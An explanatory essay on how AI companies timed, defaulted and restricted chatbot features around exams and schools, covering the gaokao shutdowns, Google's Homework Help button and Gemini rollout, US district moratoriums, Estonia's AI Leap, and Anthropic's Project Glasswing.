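Moonshot's method was simple but also blocked photographs that had nothing to do with an exam. Alibaba and ByteDance's approach left more of the product working but needed software that could tell a test paper from a landscape. None of the companies could limit the restriction to candidates. University students with finals that week complained online that they were "the real victims of the Gaokao", according to AsianFin's *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (2025).

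The companies did the same in 2026, when 12.9 million people registered for the exam. On the first morning, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) outside an exam centre in Shenzhen sent Doubao a screenshot of a practice paper. On an iPhone, the app showed a message that the function was closed and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, the upload failed. Once the exam had begun, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same picture. Wang (2026), a technology journalist, reported that the apps still accepted typed conversation and photographs of food and scenery, and called the restrictions customary by now. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) summarised a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that homework apps for schoolchildren were also due to suspend their answers.

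### Who decided on the shutdown

It is unclear who initiated the shutdown. When a Chinese news outlet contacted the companies on 26 May 2026, Doubao's customer service said photo answers would stop, although official notices had not yet arrived. Baidu said it had received no instruction to restrict anything. A representative of iFlytek, another AI company, had no concrete instructions either but expected all the major models to have some limits. Xing (2026), a commentator for the state-run site China.com.cn, described the shutdown as industry self-discipline, and Shandong's economic radio station (2026) called it an industry consensus.

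The companies may have acted without a formal order, but the government had made its wishes easy to guess. In January China's Ministry of Education (2026) told provinces to clean up exam-related material online and to act against cheating by phone, though its notice does not mention chatbots. In June the Guangdong police said they would target smart glasses and watches connected to AI models (Zhang, 2026). A company whose chatbot had helped someone cheat could have expected serious trouble, so the companies were under pressure.

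The benefit of switching features off is hard to measure. AsianFin knew of no publicly reported case of AI cheating in the gaokao, and the authorities already banned phones from exam rooms and used signal jammers. Some internet users asked why exams needed another control. In *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026), the internet-law scholar Xie Yongjiang argues that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole in an exam's organisation. This is a reasonable case for a second barrier, since AI would let a candidate with hidden smart glasses cheat without a skilled accomplice outside.

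The companies also lost little from the barrier, which lasted a few hours a day. Immediately afterwards, they were competing for the same families' attention. More than 10 million people used Baidu's AI assistant for university applications on 25 June 2025 alone, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). The companies probably gained more from a reputation for protecting the exam than they lost by withholding answers.

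They did much less about homework. Ding reports that the education ministry's rules of May 2025 barred students from using AI-generated content as answers in homework and tests. But photo answers came back as soon as each exam session ended.

### Google's homework button

In September 2025 Google drew students' attention to a Chrome feature when many teachers would have wanted it hidden. The browser already included Google Lens, which searches using a picture of what is on the screen. Emory University's *What is Google's "Homework Help"?* (2025) explains that if a student had signed in to Chrome and the browser detected a course on Canvas, a widely used learning platform, the Lens button changed its name to "Homework Help". Clicking it sent a screenshot of the page to Google, which made it easy to get answers to quiz questions.

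D2L (2025), which makes the rival platform Brightspace, dates the button's release to 2 September, though University of Alabama's *Google Chrome Homework Help* mentions it in a slightly earlier version of Chrome. Either way, it arrived near the start of the American academic year. Alabama told its staff that the university did not manage or control the tool. Lesley University's *New Chrome "Homework Help" Feature* warned that Google had turned it on by default and that the screenshots might contain student information covered by American privacy law.

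Universities had some protection for formal exams. The University of Missouri System (2025) worked with Honorlock, which makes software for supervising online tests. If a student opened the homework panel during a protected exam, Honorlock stopped the exam until the student closed the panel and acknowledged that the tool was not allowed. Work set without Honorlock did not have this protection.

Ian Linkletter, a librarian at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, alerted a Washington Post columnist to the button. In the column, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Linkletter accused Google of "trying to make instructors give up on regulating AI in their classroom". Several days after the columnist contacted Google, the company said it had paused the button but did not commit to keeping it off. In a message that D2L passed on to its customers, Google said the button was a test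 of a shortcut to Lens and that it would take feedback into account.

The button was only a shortcut. A member of the Canvas Community (2025), the platform's user forum, pointed out that even with the button paused, anyone could still open Lens from the address bar on any website. But a student who had never heard of Lens was more likely to use it when a button beside the quiz offered help with homework. Google could remove the button quickly because it gave up very little. The episode also showed that a browser can recognise a course page, so its developer could use that ability to turn a feature off there.

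### Agents inside Canvas

A student can ask an AI agent to finish the week's quiz, and it will open the course, read the questions and submit the answers. OpenAI released an agent for ChatGPT in July 2025 and Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, that October. The AI search company Perplexity made its AI browser, Comet, free to everyone the same month.

Instructure, which owns Canvas, opposed cheating but doubted it could block the agents. According to The Independent, its chief academic officer, Melissa Loble, was working to prevent students from using AI study aids to cheat, and said the company did not "support or condone" Google's button. But the accepted answer on the Canvas forum suggested that institutions consider proctoring tools or lockdown browsers, which stop students from opening anything else during a quiz. Later in the autumn, Instructure told The Verge that it could not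 control software running on a student's own device. The company also had a commercial interest in AI, having announced a partnership with OpenAI in July to build AI into Canvas assignments.

In a statement that autumn, the Modern Language Association, which represents teachers of languages and literature, called on technology companies to let teachers control whether students could use agents and other AI tools in their courses. In effect, it was asking that these tools be used only with the consent of each course's teacher, which went further than advice on supervising exams.

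The companies that make agents mostly treated cheating with them as a matter of student conduct. When a student posted a video of Comet completing an online course, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied that people should absolutely not do this. A spokesperson told The Verge that people had used every learning tool since the abacus to cheat, and that cheaters mainly cheat themselves. OpenAI's main product response for students was study mode, which it added to ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks guiding questions instead of simply giving the answer, but students can turn it off at any time.

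Instructure was probably right that it could not solve the problem alone. A lockdown browser suits a one-hour quiz but not a week of reading and discussion posts, and it is a nuisance for honest students. Agent makers are better placed to address the problem because their software has to interpret a page before acting on it, but they can't tell what a particular teacher allows. A professor may encourage students to use AI on a practice quiz, and a student with a disability may rely on an agent to operate the page.

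Teachers could supply that information through a Canvas setting that marks a quiz as closed to agents. Instructure would have to build the setting, and the agent makers would have to obey it. Neither step is much use without the other, so each company can truthfully say it can't fix the problem alone. An agent whose maker ignored the setting would still get through, but the setting would stop casual use of the best-known products.

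### Free subscriptions before finals

AI companies pay attention to the academic calendar when looking for customers. In early April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT Plus, which normally cost $20 a month, free to college students in the United States and Canada until the end of May. The offer covered spring finals at most universities. Two weeks later Google offered American college students a free subscription to its more capable AI products until the end of finals in spring 2026.

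Students have good reasons to want help before exams, and a free offer reduces the advantage of those who can afford a subscription. But universities were relying on take-home exams and final essays to set grades in the same weeks, and the offers gave students stronger models to use on that work.

The school year doesn't seem to have affected when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but by 2025 the company was planning a promotion to cover finals. It could as easily have told universities, before the term began, what its products would be able to do by exam time.

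### Why the gaokao was easier to protect

The gaokao has a published timetable, so a company knows when to turn a feature off and on again. A quiz in Canvas, however, may stay open for a week while another class uses similar questions for practice. Thousands of institutions follow different calendars, so some university is nearly always holding an exam. A developer that suspended photo answers during every exam could hardly ever offer the feature.

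A printed test paper is also easy to recognise in a photograph, while a typed request for an essay looks much the same whoever sends it.

The Chinese government also has power over every chatbot company in the country, and the main companies all acted at the same time, so none of them lost users to a rival that kept answering. AsianFin noted that ChatGPT and Claude could still solve gaokao questions, but ChatGPT was banned in mainland China. An American college has no comparable power over OpenAI or Perplexity, and a company that blocked coursework on its own would risk losing students to a competitor.

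The protection therefore went to an exam that already had invigilators, security gates and signal jammers, while unsupervised coursework, which needed it more, got very little. Some assessments, such as remote online exams with fixed hours, fall in between, and Chegg's Honor Shield is a working model for protecting them. Universities could register their exam questions and times with the main chatbot developers, whose chatbots would refuse to answer those questions until the exam closed. The scheme would share Honor Shield's weaknesses, but it would not need a government order or a shutdown that affected everybody else.

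## Google's Gemini in American classrooms, 2026

In August 2026 Google turned on its Gemini chatbot for many American schoolchildren who use Google Classroom, the platform where teachers post assignments and students hand them in. Unlike OpenAI, which had no dealings with most schools when it launched ChatGPT, Google had contracts with them and a console in which each district's administrators manage student accounts, and it could write to those administrators. The rollout still surprised many schools, and by December parents were suing Google.

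### The August default

Google was cautious at first. When it opened Gemini to teenagers' school accounts, it left the chatbot off so that administrators could decide "if and when" to activate it, according to Data Phoenix's *Google is enabling Gemini access to teens*. Gemini in Classroom, the set of Gemini features built into Google Classroom, was initially available only to users aged 18 and over, and was on by default for them, according to an early version of Google's help page for administrators, *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*. In the August 2026 version, the default is on for users of all ages.

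Students now had a Gemini tab that could turn course materials into flashcards and practice quizzes, make images, and help with mathematics and writing assignments. Jiang (2026) explains in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that the tab appeared only in districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a study tool. Google left Gemini off in districts that had turned it off for students, but it treated permission for one product as permission for another. A district that had approved Gemini Notebook for summarising readings now had a chatbot in the same place as students' homework.

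Google said in its defence that it had announced the plan in a June blog post, which gave schools time to prepare, and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. The post was probably *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026), which Google published on 25 June. Mennuti, who leads the Classroom product, described activities that teachers would set up "in the coming months", using class materials of their choice. The post does not mention a new default for students under 18, though it refers readers to a separate launch guide for the full list of changes. An administrator who read only the post would have expected teachers to start the activities, and would not have expected a tab that students could open themselves.

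The New York Times reported the change on 14 August. Torney writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that several administrators told the newspaper they had learned of it only afterwards. Michael Martin, the new principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, found out from a news story. He told Jiang that Gemini was off at his school because teachers "as a whole haven't been trained to use it". Google deals mainly with technology administrators, so districts that did not tell their principals may be partly at fault.

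Google had given clearer notice the year before, when it told administrators that it would turn on Gemini and its notebook tool for existing customers unless they opted out by 1 August 2025. It also told them where to turn the tools off and promised another message once the change was complete. LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12*, a page from a technology service for New York schools, gives these terms. A blog post about teacher-led activities gave administrators much less to act on.

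In January the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, rated Gemini's school version "High Risk", partly because it treated a sixth-grader and a high-school senior alike and missed signs of psychosis and mania. Once a school had turned the chatbot on, administrators could not stop students from discussing their mental health with it. These are good reasons for Google to ask a district before turning it on for its youngest students. Robbie Torney, who heads the institute's AI assessments, complained that Google's approach "defaults to adoption, rather than permission".

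Rival companies were more restrictive. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, is off by default in school accounts, and administrators can turn it on only for students aged 13 or over. Anthropic bars minors from using Claude. Jiang reports that Gemini was the only chatbot available to schoolchildren of every age.

Justin Reich, the MIT researcher who distinguishes adoption from arrival, told Jiang that districts had to decide almost at once whether to block Gemini. In his view, this taught them that they must manage technological change "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it". Gemini had entered schools inside software they had already chosen, a route that Reich and Jesse Dukes had described earlier.

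Martin made the best point in Google's favour when he said that nearly all his students could already reach the chatbot on their phones. The tab gave them little they did not already have. But it made Gemini available through a school-issued account, which students and parents could reasonably take as a sign of the school's approval.

### One-year limits in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September the two largest American school districts each announced a one-year limit on students' use of generative AI. Neither district banned AI completely, though headlines called New York's limit a ban. The table draws on *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) and *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (ABC News, 2026).

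| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | Elementary and middle school, up to 8th grade (ages 13 to 14) | All grades, about 378,000 students |
| What the limit covers | All software with generative AI that students use directly | Generative AI on the district's devices |
| High-school students | May use a few approved tools, some in pilots that a teacher supervises | Under the same limit as younger students |
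| Staff | May use AI for lesson planning and administration | Keep their access |

New York also barred companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, for students of every age. Neither limit covers a student's own phone at home. All high-school students will get AI literacy classes twice a year.

In March, New York City had proposed much looser guidance, which left most choices to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the district shelved it, and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft "missed the mark". Google's August default was not the main cause of the city's later decision. The decision in Los Angeles surprised even some district officials, and parents who had come to a committee meeting to demand limits had to rewrite their speeches on the spot.

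The same districts only had to filter a website when they blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. The new limits also cover AI built into software that schools already use, and districts depend on vendors to provide a way to turn it off. Michael Mulgrew, president of New York's teachers' union, wanted the city to "start at the source" by demanding safeguards in the products it buys. Otherwise, he said, teachers would have to work out "after the fact" whether their software complied with the policy.

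### Search with AI, or no Search

Political pressure on Google grew during the autumn. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reported on 28 October that a Republican and a Democratic senator had asked the company to explain its research. Six days later Google reversed its August default. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be "entirely off" for school students until administrators turned them on.

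Many schools had wanted the first three turned off, but few had asked to lose Search. Phillips told reporters that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", so Google would not offer Search without AI. Schools that wanted AI off "have the choice to not have Search on at all", he said, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026).

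Early coverage, including ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026), suggested that a school had to accept all of Google's AI tools to keep Search. Google clarified the same day that schools could turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still have Search. Schools could not remove AI Overviews, the written summaries above search results, or AI Mode, which answers in conversation.

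| What a district wants | What it can do under the new policy |
|---|---|
| No decision yet | Nothing; Gemini and Search both stay off |
| Search but not Gemini | Turn on Search and accept AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Search and Gemini | Turn on both |
| Search without AI | Find another search engine |

Google's post gave no start date. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company told the New York Times it expected to make the change in early 2027, while LA School Report gives January. If the policy starts on 1 January, districts will have had 59 days' notice, including Thanksgiving and most of the winter holidays. They also lacked details, which Google promised to share "with schools in the coming months" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). Two months is long enough to choose a setting in a console,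 but short for replacing the search engine in a district with several hundred thousand students.

Schools that turn on Search will choose between two modes, neither of which removes AI entirely, according to Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026). The default will be built around Guided Learning, a tutoring feature that asks a student questions step by step and holds back the final answer. The other mode is presumably Search much as it works now.

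### Google's tutor

Google has a reasonable case for the November policy. Administrators control each product, a school that does nothing gets no AI, and the default version of Search should make it harder to copy an answer. A student who pastes in a physics problem or asks for a book report will get prompts to work through the task. No general-purpose chatbot had a comparable safeguard in 2022. Google can also apply this safeguard more sensibly than OpenAI could have then, because it can tell from a school account that the user is a student.

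There is some evidence that the tutor works. Google DeepMind ran a randomised trial with Sierra Leone's education ministry and Fab AI, involving 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools. After eight weeks, students who had used Guided Learning in Gemini scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the control group. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical student there gains only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. In a half-day trial with more than 300 students at the University of Tokyo, statistics scores rose by 5.3 percentage points with ordinary online resources and by 8.1 points when students had Guided Learning as well.

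The Sierra Leone result is better than the hints-only chatbot's result in the Turkish trial. However, Google was testing its own product, and students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most. Neither trial shows what a student will do late at night with an essay due the next morning. Torney's institute tested Gemini's school version in January and found that students could easily switch out of Guided Learning, after which the chatbot would write a full essay on request.

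The same institute gave AI Overviews and AI Mode its worst rating after they completed all 180 homework tasks in its tests. Education Week reported in July that they did so without the mild resistance that other Gemini products sometimes offered. Guided Learning in Search is meant to correct this, but it starts only when Google's software recognises a request for "certain types of homework help", so a student may be able to avoid it by rewording the question.

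Google planned to pilot the feature in selected American schools from late November and collect teachers' views before offering it to other districts. This staged release, with some consultation, was a real improvement on August, but the pilot had only weeks to influence a policy due early in the new year. Google also said it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers before changing the controls. They had asked for control over AI, and Google gave them most of what they asked for, but there is no sign that they asked for Search and AI to be bundled.

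### What a default does to notice

If Google writes to 1,000 districts about a new feature and 300 miss the message, a feature that is on by default goes live in those 300 without their having decided anything. If it is off by default, they lack only something they have never used, and they can turn it on when they hear about it. Notice is still helpful when a feature is off, but a district can safely miss it, whereas notice of a feature that is on has to reach the right person, who has to understand it and act before the deadline. When Turnitin switched on its detector for its customers, few of them turned it off.

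Search is different because schools already depend on it. If 300 districts miss the message about the new policy, their students will return to school to find that Search does not work. Phillips said the students would see a message from their school saying it was unavailable. The off default protects those districts from AI they never chose, but when they miss the notice, it also takes away a tool they use every day.

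Combining Search with AI causes a further problem that earlier notice cannot solve. The Los Angeles school district has barred its students from generative AI until the end of the school year. Under Google's new policy, it can either drop Search or turn it on and look for a way to block the AI. Two months' warning gives the district time to look for another search engine, as some schools are doing, but the district wants Search without AI, and no amount of warning adds that option.

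It also becomes harder to know what a school has agreed to. An administrator who turns on Search so that students can research the Civil War also accepts AI Overviews. If Google later reports that most districts turned on Search with AI, the figure will be weak evidence of how many wanted the AI.

### Los Angeles turns off the summaries

In November the Los Angeles school district disabled AI Overviews on the devices it issues to students. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told a school board committee that it had already disabled AI Mode at the start of the school year. He called Google's policy "a deeper embedding of AI into the education suite" and drew applause when he said that the district was not bound to Google's products.

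Torney had written in August that nobody, including administrators, could turn off the AI in Search, and Google says it cannot take AI out of its search products. The Los Angeles district's action suggests that schools can at least keep the summaries off their own devices. Google may still be right, because AI may also help select and rank the results below the summaries. But "integration" is now a weaker reason why a child cannot have a plain list of links. Los Angeles acted before the new policy took effect, and its method may stop working in 2027.

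PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026) reports that the district made no formal announcement and that the change surprised parents and students.

### The lawsuit and the lawmakers' letter

On 1 December, parents from eight states sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and DeepMind in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want to represent millions of American families in a class action. They are seeking an order that would remove Gemini from Google's education products or, failing that, let schools and parents control whether students interact with AI. They are not seeking damages, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026).

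Nobody disputes that Google turned on Gemini for many students in August or that it will not offer schools Search without AI. The rest of the case consists of allegations that the court has not yet tested. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from one of the firms that brought the suit, accuses Google of knowingly distributing defective products to schools and of using a monopoly to coerce them. The complaint also alleges that Google's AI has encouraged children to kill themselves, run away from home and cut off their parents.

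Boston University's case against the essay websites failed partly because the university could not put a dollar figure on the damage to each degree. Parents who ask only for a court order rather than money may avoid some of that difficulty, but they will still have to show that Gemini harmed their children, many of whom also use other chatbots.

The alternative order is close to a demand for consent. Google's November policy partly meets that demand, because schools will be able to refuse Gemini, but it doesn't cover the AI in Search or let parents turn the AI off themselves. One of the parents, who spoke anonymously, had tried to keep her son away from screens but bought a Chromebook, Google's low-cost laptop, because his homework was online. She worried that monitoring his every keystroke would damage the trust between them.

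Google replied that it would review the claims. In ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), the company says that its tools are "designed to support classroom learning" and that schools can manage access to them and set digital curfews.

On the same day, Democratic members of Congress asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) reports that they accused Google of trying to "strong-arm schools". In a letter led by Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, they argue that Google is using its dominance in search to push Guided Learning ahead of competing tutors from many other companies.

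Their argument is stronger for Search than for Classroom. Guided Learning is available in Classroom only where a school has enabled Gemini, so a district can refuse it there without losing anything else. In Search it will be the default, and a district that wants Google's search engine must accept some form of AI. The FTC's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, told senators that the agency took the issue "very, very seriously" but would not say whether it had opened an investigation. Senator Ed Markey had already said the policy put schools in an "impossible position", as CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) reported, and some of Google's own employees had criticised it.

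Google had often acted quickly once people complained. It paused Chrome's homework button within days of a columnist's questions in 2025, and it announced the end of the August default within three months. It could have heard the same objections before August by writing to administrators in the districts that already used Gemini.

### Microsoft's contract terms

Microsoft, which competes with Google for school customers, has offered districts terms that they can enforce. On 2 December it published a guide that explains to parents how its AI tools work in schools and what controls teachers have. The guide accompanies a contract rider that districts can add to their existing agreements. The American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, wrote the rider and unveiled it in September. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes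 the main terms.

- Microsoft may not use data from students or teachers to train AI models.
- It may not offer students companion chatbots designed to create emotional attachment.
- It must report a data breach within 72 hours.
- A district can end the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms.

Anthropic has since adopted the same standards. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, said companies had a "special responsibility" to make such commitments until lawmakers wrote rules.

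The rider gives districts a remedy that Google's customers lacked in August, when they could only change a setting and complain. A union also wrote the terms, so teachers had a say through an organisation that represents a large part of the profession. This weakens the excuse that a developer cannot consult schools because there are too many of them.

But the terms Keierleber describes deal mostly with privacy and emotional safety. They do not require Microsoft to warn a district before adding a feature or changing a default, and they do not address chatbots that do students' homework. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigned for New York's moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did not deal with the effects of AI on learning and well-being. By early December, about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest. The same rider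 could easily include a clause requiring, say, one full term's notice before any change to students' default settings, and a district could enforce it the same way as the rule on data breaches.

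## Two introductions where those affected heard first

Some American principals learned about Google's August default from the news. Estonia, by contrast, trained school leaders and teachers for months before students got a learning app. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to a model that could find dangerous flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems first. Comparing these cases with ChatGPT's launch helps explain why only some institutions get a warning.

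### Estonia's AI Leap

AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) is a national programme that gives upper-secondary students and their teachers AI tools and training. Schools heard about these tools well in advance, but the programme could not give them notice of chatbots in general, which had arrived long before. At the start of 2024, 90 percent of Estonian upper-secondary students had already used AI in their studies, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the national teachers' newspaper, Õpetajate Leht. Ten months later, 47 percent of teachers had still never used it at work.

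President Alar Karis started AI Leap and is its patron. According to Eurydice, the EU's education information network, the president's digital advisers and the education ministry set it up with technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise. According to Visak (2026), who runs AI Leap, the ministry handles policy and infrastructure, while universities help develop the programme and study its effects. The Estonian Language Institute supplies language data, school leaders manage the change in their schools, and teachers and students help with the design. The state pays half the cost and private backers pay the rest.

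The AI companies had to compete for this business. A timetable on AI Leap's earlier website set aside summer 2025 for testing Gemini and ChatGPT, while negotiations continued with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. This is close to what Reich and Dukes call adoption, except that a whole country was doing it at once.

The ministry planned for 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers to join on 1 September 2025, according to its announcement, *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that about 4,900 teachers eventually took part. Visak told GovInsider that upper-secondary schools went first because their curriculum is flexible, which let the team test and change things faster.

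Teachers started well before most students. Their support was scheduled to begin in August 2025, with training, access to AI tools, a learning community in every school and an online space for sharing materials. Apolitical, an online network for public servants, reports that about 900 students tried a learning app between October and December. By the end of the year, nine in ten school leaders had taken part in training. The app opened to all the programme's students in late January 2026.

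The app is meant to make students think. If a student asks about the chemical properties of metals, it asks what the student already knows or whether the student can think of a reactive metal. That example comes from evidence to an Irish parliamentary committee, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app to boost critical thinking*. Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told the committee that schools join voluntarily. The supplier may not train its model on students' conversations, which the students who tested the app said they valued.

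AI Leap's foundation commissioned an independent risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The experts identified 12 risks, which AI Leap lists on its website. Among them are that the app may make student assessment less reliable and weaken the culture of honest learning, that schools may lack the means to meet their legal duties, that a supplier may raise its prices, and that a foreign company's product may carry values that conflict with Estonia's. The work began on 22 January 2026, just before the app opened to everyone, and ended on 30 June, so its recommendations came too late for the first year but in time for the programme's expansion that autumn.

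### The first year's results

Students were slow to take up the app. By March 2026, 7,700 of the 20,000 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used it each week, or fewer than one in five of all the students.

The teachers' results look much better than the students'. In the programme's first-year survey, 794 of 828 teachers used AI at work, and 723 estimated that it saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. The 182 students who rated the app gave it 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score, the percentage who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not, was −27.5. OpenAI repeated these figures in its November 2026 report, *Responsible AI in Education*. The Korean summary *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (박정환, 2026) compared them with the original documents.

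Both groups may be unrepresentative. The 828 teachers were about a sixth of those in the programme, and keen users may have been more likely to respond. Nearly all of them used AI, but this is weak evidence of the training's effect, because American principals reported a similar rise in use without a national programme. The 182 students were a tiny share of the app's users, and annoyed students have more reason than satisfied ones to fill in a rating form.

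Still, the complaint behind the low rating is easy to believe. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026), an Estonian newspaper article, reports that students think the app asks too many questions, and that some prefer another chatbot that simply gives the answer. The 900 students who had tested the app liked being asked questions, but they may have been more willing than average or had less homework due at the time. Texas Instruments also found its less sophisticated users harder to hear from.

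Jaan Aru, the University of Tartu researcher who leads the programme's impact study, said students learn better with an app that guides them step by step, but may not prefer it. If he is right, low ratings do not prove that the app teaches badly. Visak accepts that an app built only on asking questions may not appeal to enough students, and he expects changes based on research. Nobody has yet measured whether students in the programme learn more.

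Preparation also varied widely between schools. A student in AI Leap's student programme, initially sceptical of AI, interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April 2026, and wrote in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that the biggest surprise was the gap between schools. In some, people did not even know how to create an account. Most school leaders had been trained by then, but that had evidently not been enough.

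Teachers still wanted to know which student data they may enter into an AI tool and whether they may copy textbook pages into one. Visak's first aim for the coming years is clearer agreements in schools on when students may use AI. After a year of organised preparation, Estonian teachers had much the same questions that American teachers had in 2023, but they now had colleagues and a national body to help answer them.

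The programme expanded to vocational schools in autumn 2026. In Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), Visak said that, as far as the team knew, every vocational school had asked to join. Other countries may find the programme hard to copy. Kalda told the Irish committee that a small country perhaps finds this easier, and the University of Tartu researcher Emanuele Bardone, interviewed in Education Technology Society's *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, also doubts that it would transfer easily. The Los Angeles school district alone has almost 19 times as many students as AI Leap had in its first year.

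### OpenAI's report and the missing guidance

OpenAI now works with several governments on AI in schools through Education for Countries, a programme it announced in January (OpenAI, 2026). Estonia, Greece, Slovakia and Italy are among the countries involved. The November report draws lessons from this work.

Its main statistic comes from the youth research group ThinkYoung. Of 5,000 European students aged 13 to 19, 79 percent had used AI for homework or assignments, but only 47 percent had been shown how. OpenAI calls the difference a guidance gap. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026) noted, the company's announcement gave neither the survey dates nor the sample size. According to ThinkYoung's own report, it surveyed 500 students in each of ten countries from 14 April to 15 May 2026. Estonia therefore counted as much as Germany, so the averages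 do not represent European students as a whole.

ThinkYoung also published a more useful comparison, which OpenAI left out. Among students without guidance from a teacher, 36 percent had AI do their assignments, compared with 18 percent of those who had guidance. Guidance may not explain the whole difference, since well-run schools probably both explain AI and supervise work more closely, and students who have heard the rules may be less willing to admit breaking them. But the difference is large enough to make early guidance, which costs little, look worthwhile.

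OpenAI addresses most of its advice to governments. It wants them to set national learning goals, let teachers decide where AI is useful, and combine access to AI with lessons about it. One of its examples is the rules Greece adopted in May 2026. As OpenAI describes them, schools choose whether to take part, trained teachers supervise, and each school appoints an AI coordinator. The rules also require a privacy assessment before a tool is introduced and ban fully automated grading. In effect, Greek schools get notice of tools that arrive through the ministry and can refuse them, but this doesn't extend to chatbots on students' phones.

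OpenAI supplies products the report discusses, so it has an interest in presenting these partnerships well. It partly offsets this by stating that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and by urging governments to arrange independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. On its web page *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, OpenAI says that teachers matter more as AI becomes more capable. This is sensible, but the guidance gap exists partly because OpenAI released ChatGPT before anyone had a chance to write guidance.

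### ChatGPT for Teachers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers on 19 November 2025, almost three years after it released ChatGPT. The service is free until June 2027 for American educators who can prove they work in a school. OpenAI does not train its models on what teachers enter unless they allow it, and districts can manage their staff's accounts.

Teachers had some influence on the product. According to OpenAI's *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025), the company talked to educators who already used ChatGPT and put their examples into the product, such as planning a 20-day science unit. It also began working with a first group of 16 districts and school organisations, which had nearly 150,000 teachers and staff. One was Fairfax County in Virginia, which had banned ChatGPT in the chatbot's first months. The group and Delaware's education department would give feedback as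 the product spread. The districts' feedback was meant to shape later improvements, so this was consultation on a product already in use.

OpenAI promised to give advance notice of any change after the free period so that schools could decide whether to continue. This gives schools notice and a right to refuse, but only for the teachers' product, not for the ordinary chatbot that students may use for essays. Axios' *OpenAI launches bespoke ChatGPT for teachers* reports that OpenAI stressed it had not designed the teachers' version for schoolchildren, many of whom are too young to use ChatGPT at all.

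Teachers were already using AI without a special version. Education Week reported that 61 percent of American teachers used AI tools in class at least a little in July 2025, up from 34 percent in December 2023.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have models with similar abilities soon, and expected that some of those developers would not be careful.

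Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave defenders what it called "a head start". It named 11 launch partners besides itself, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase, security firms such as CrowdStrike, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

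On 2 June, eight weeks later, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, all of which had to meet its security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company first worked for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which take longer to repair than to find.

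Anthropic chose which organisations to include, and it left out schools and most of the world's hospitals, water companies and small businesses. But the 50 or so organisations it included could still protect many of these, because they make the software that the others run. Microsoft, for example, can fix a flaw in Windows once and send the update to every school that uses it, and the school only has to install it.

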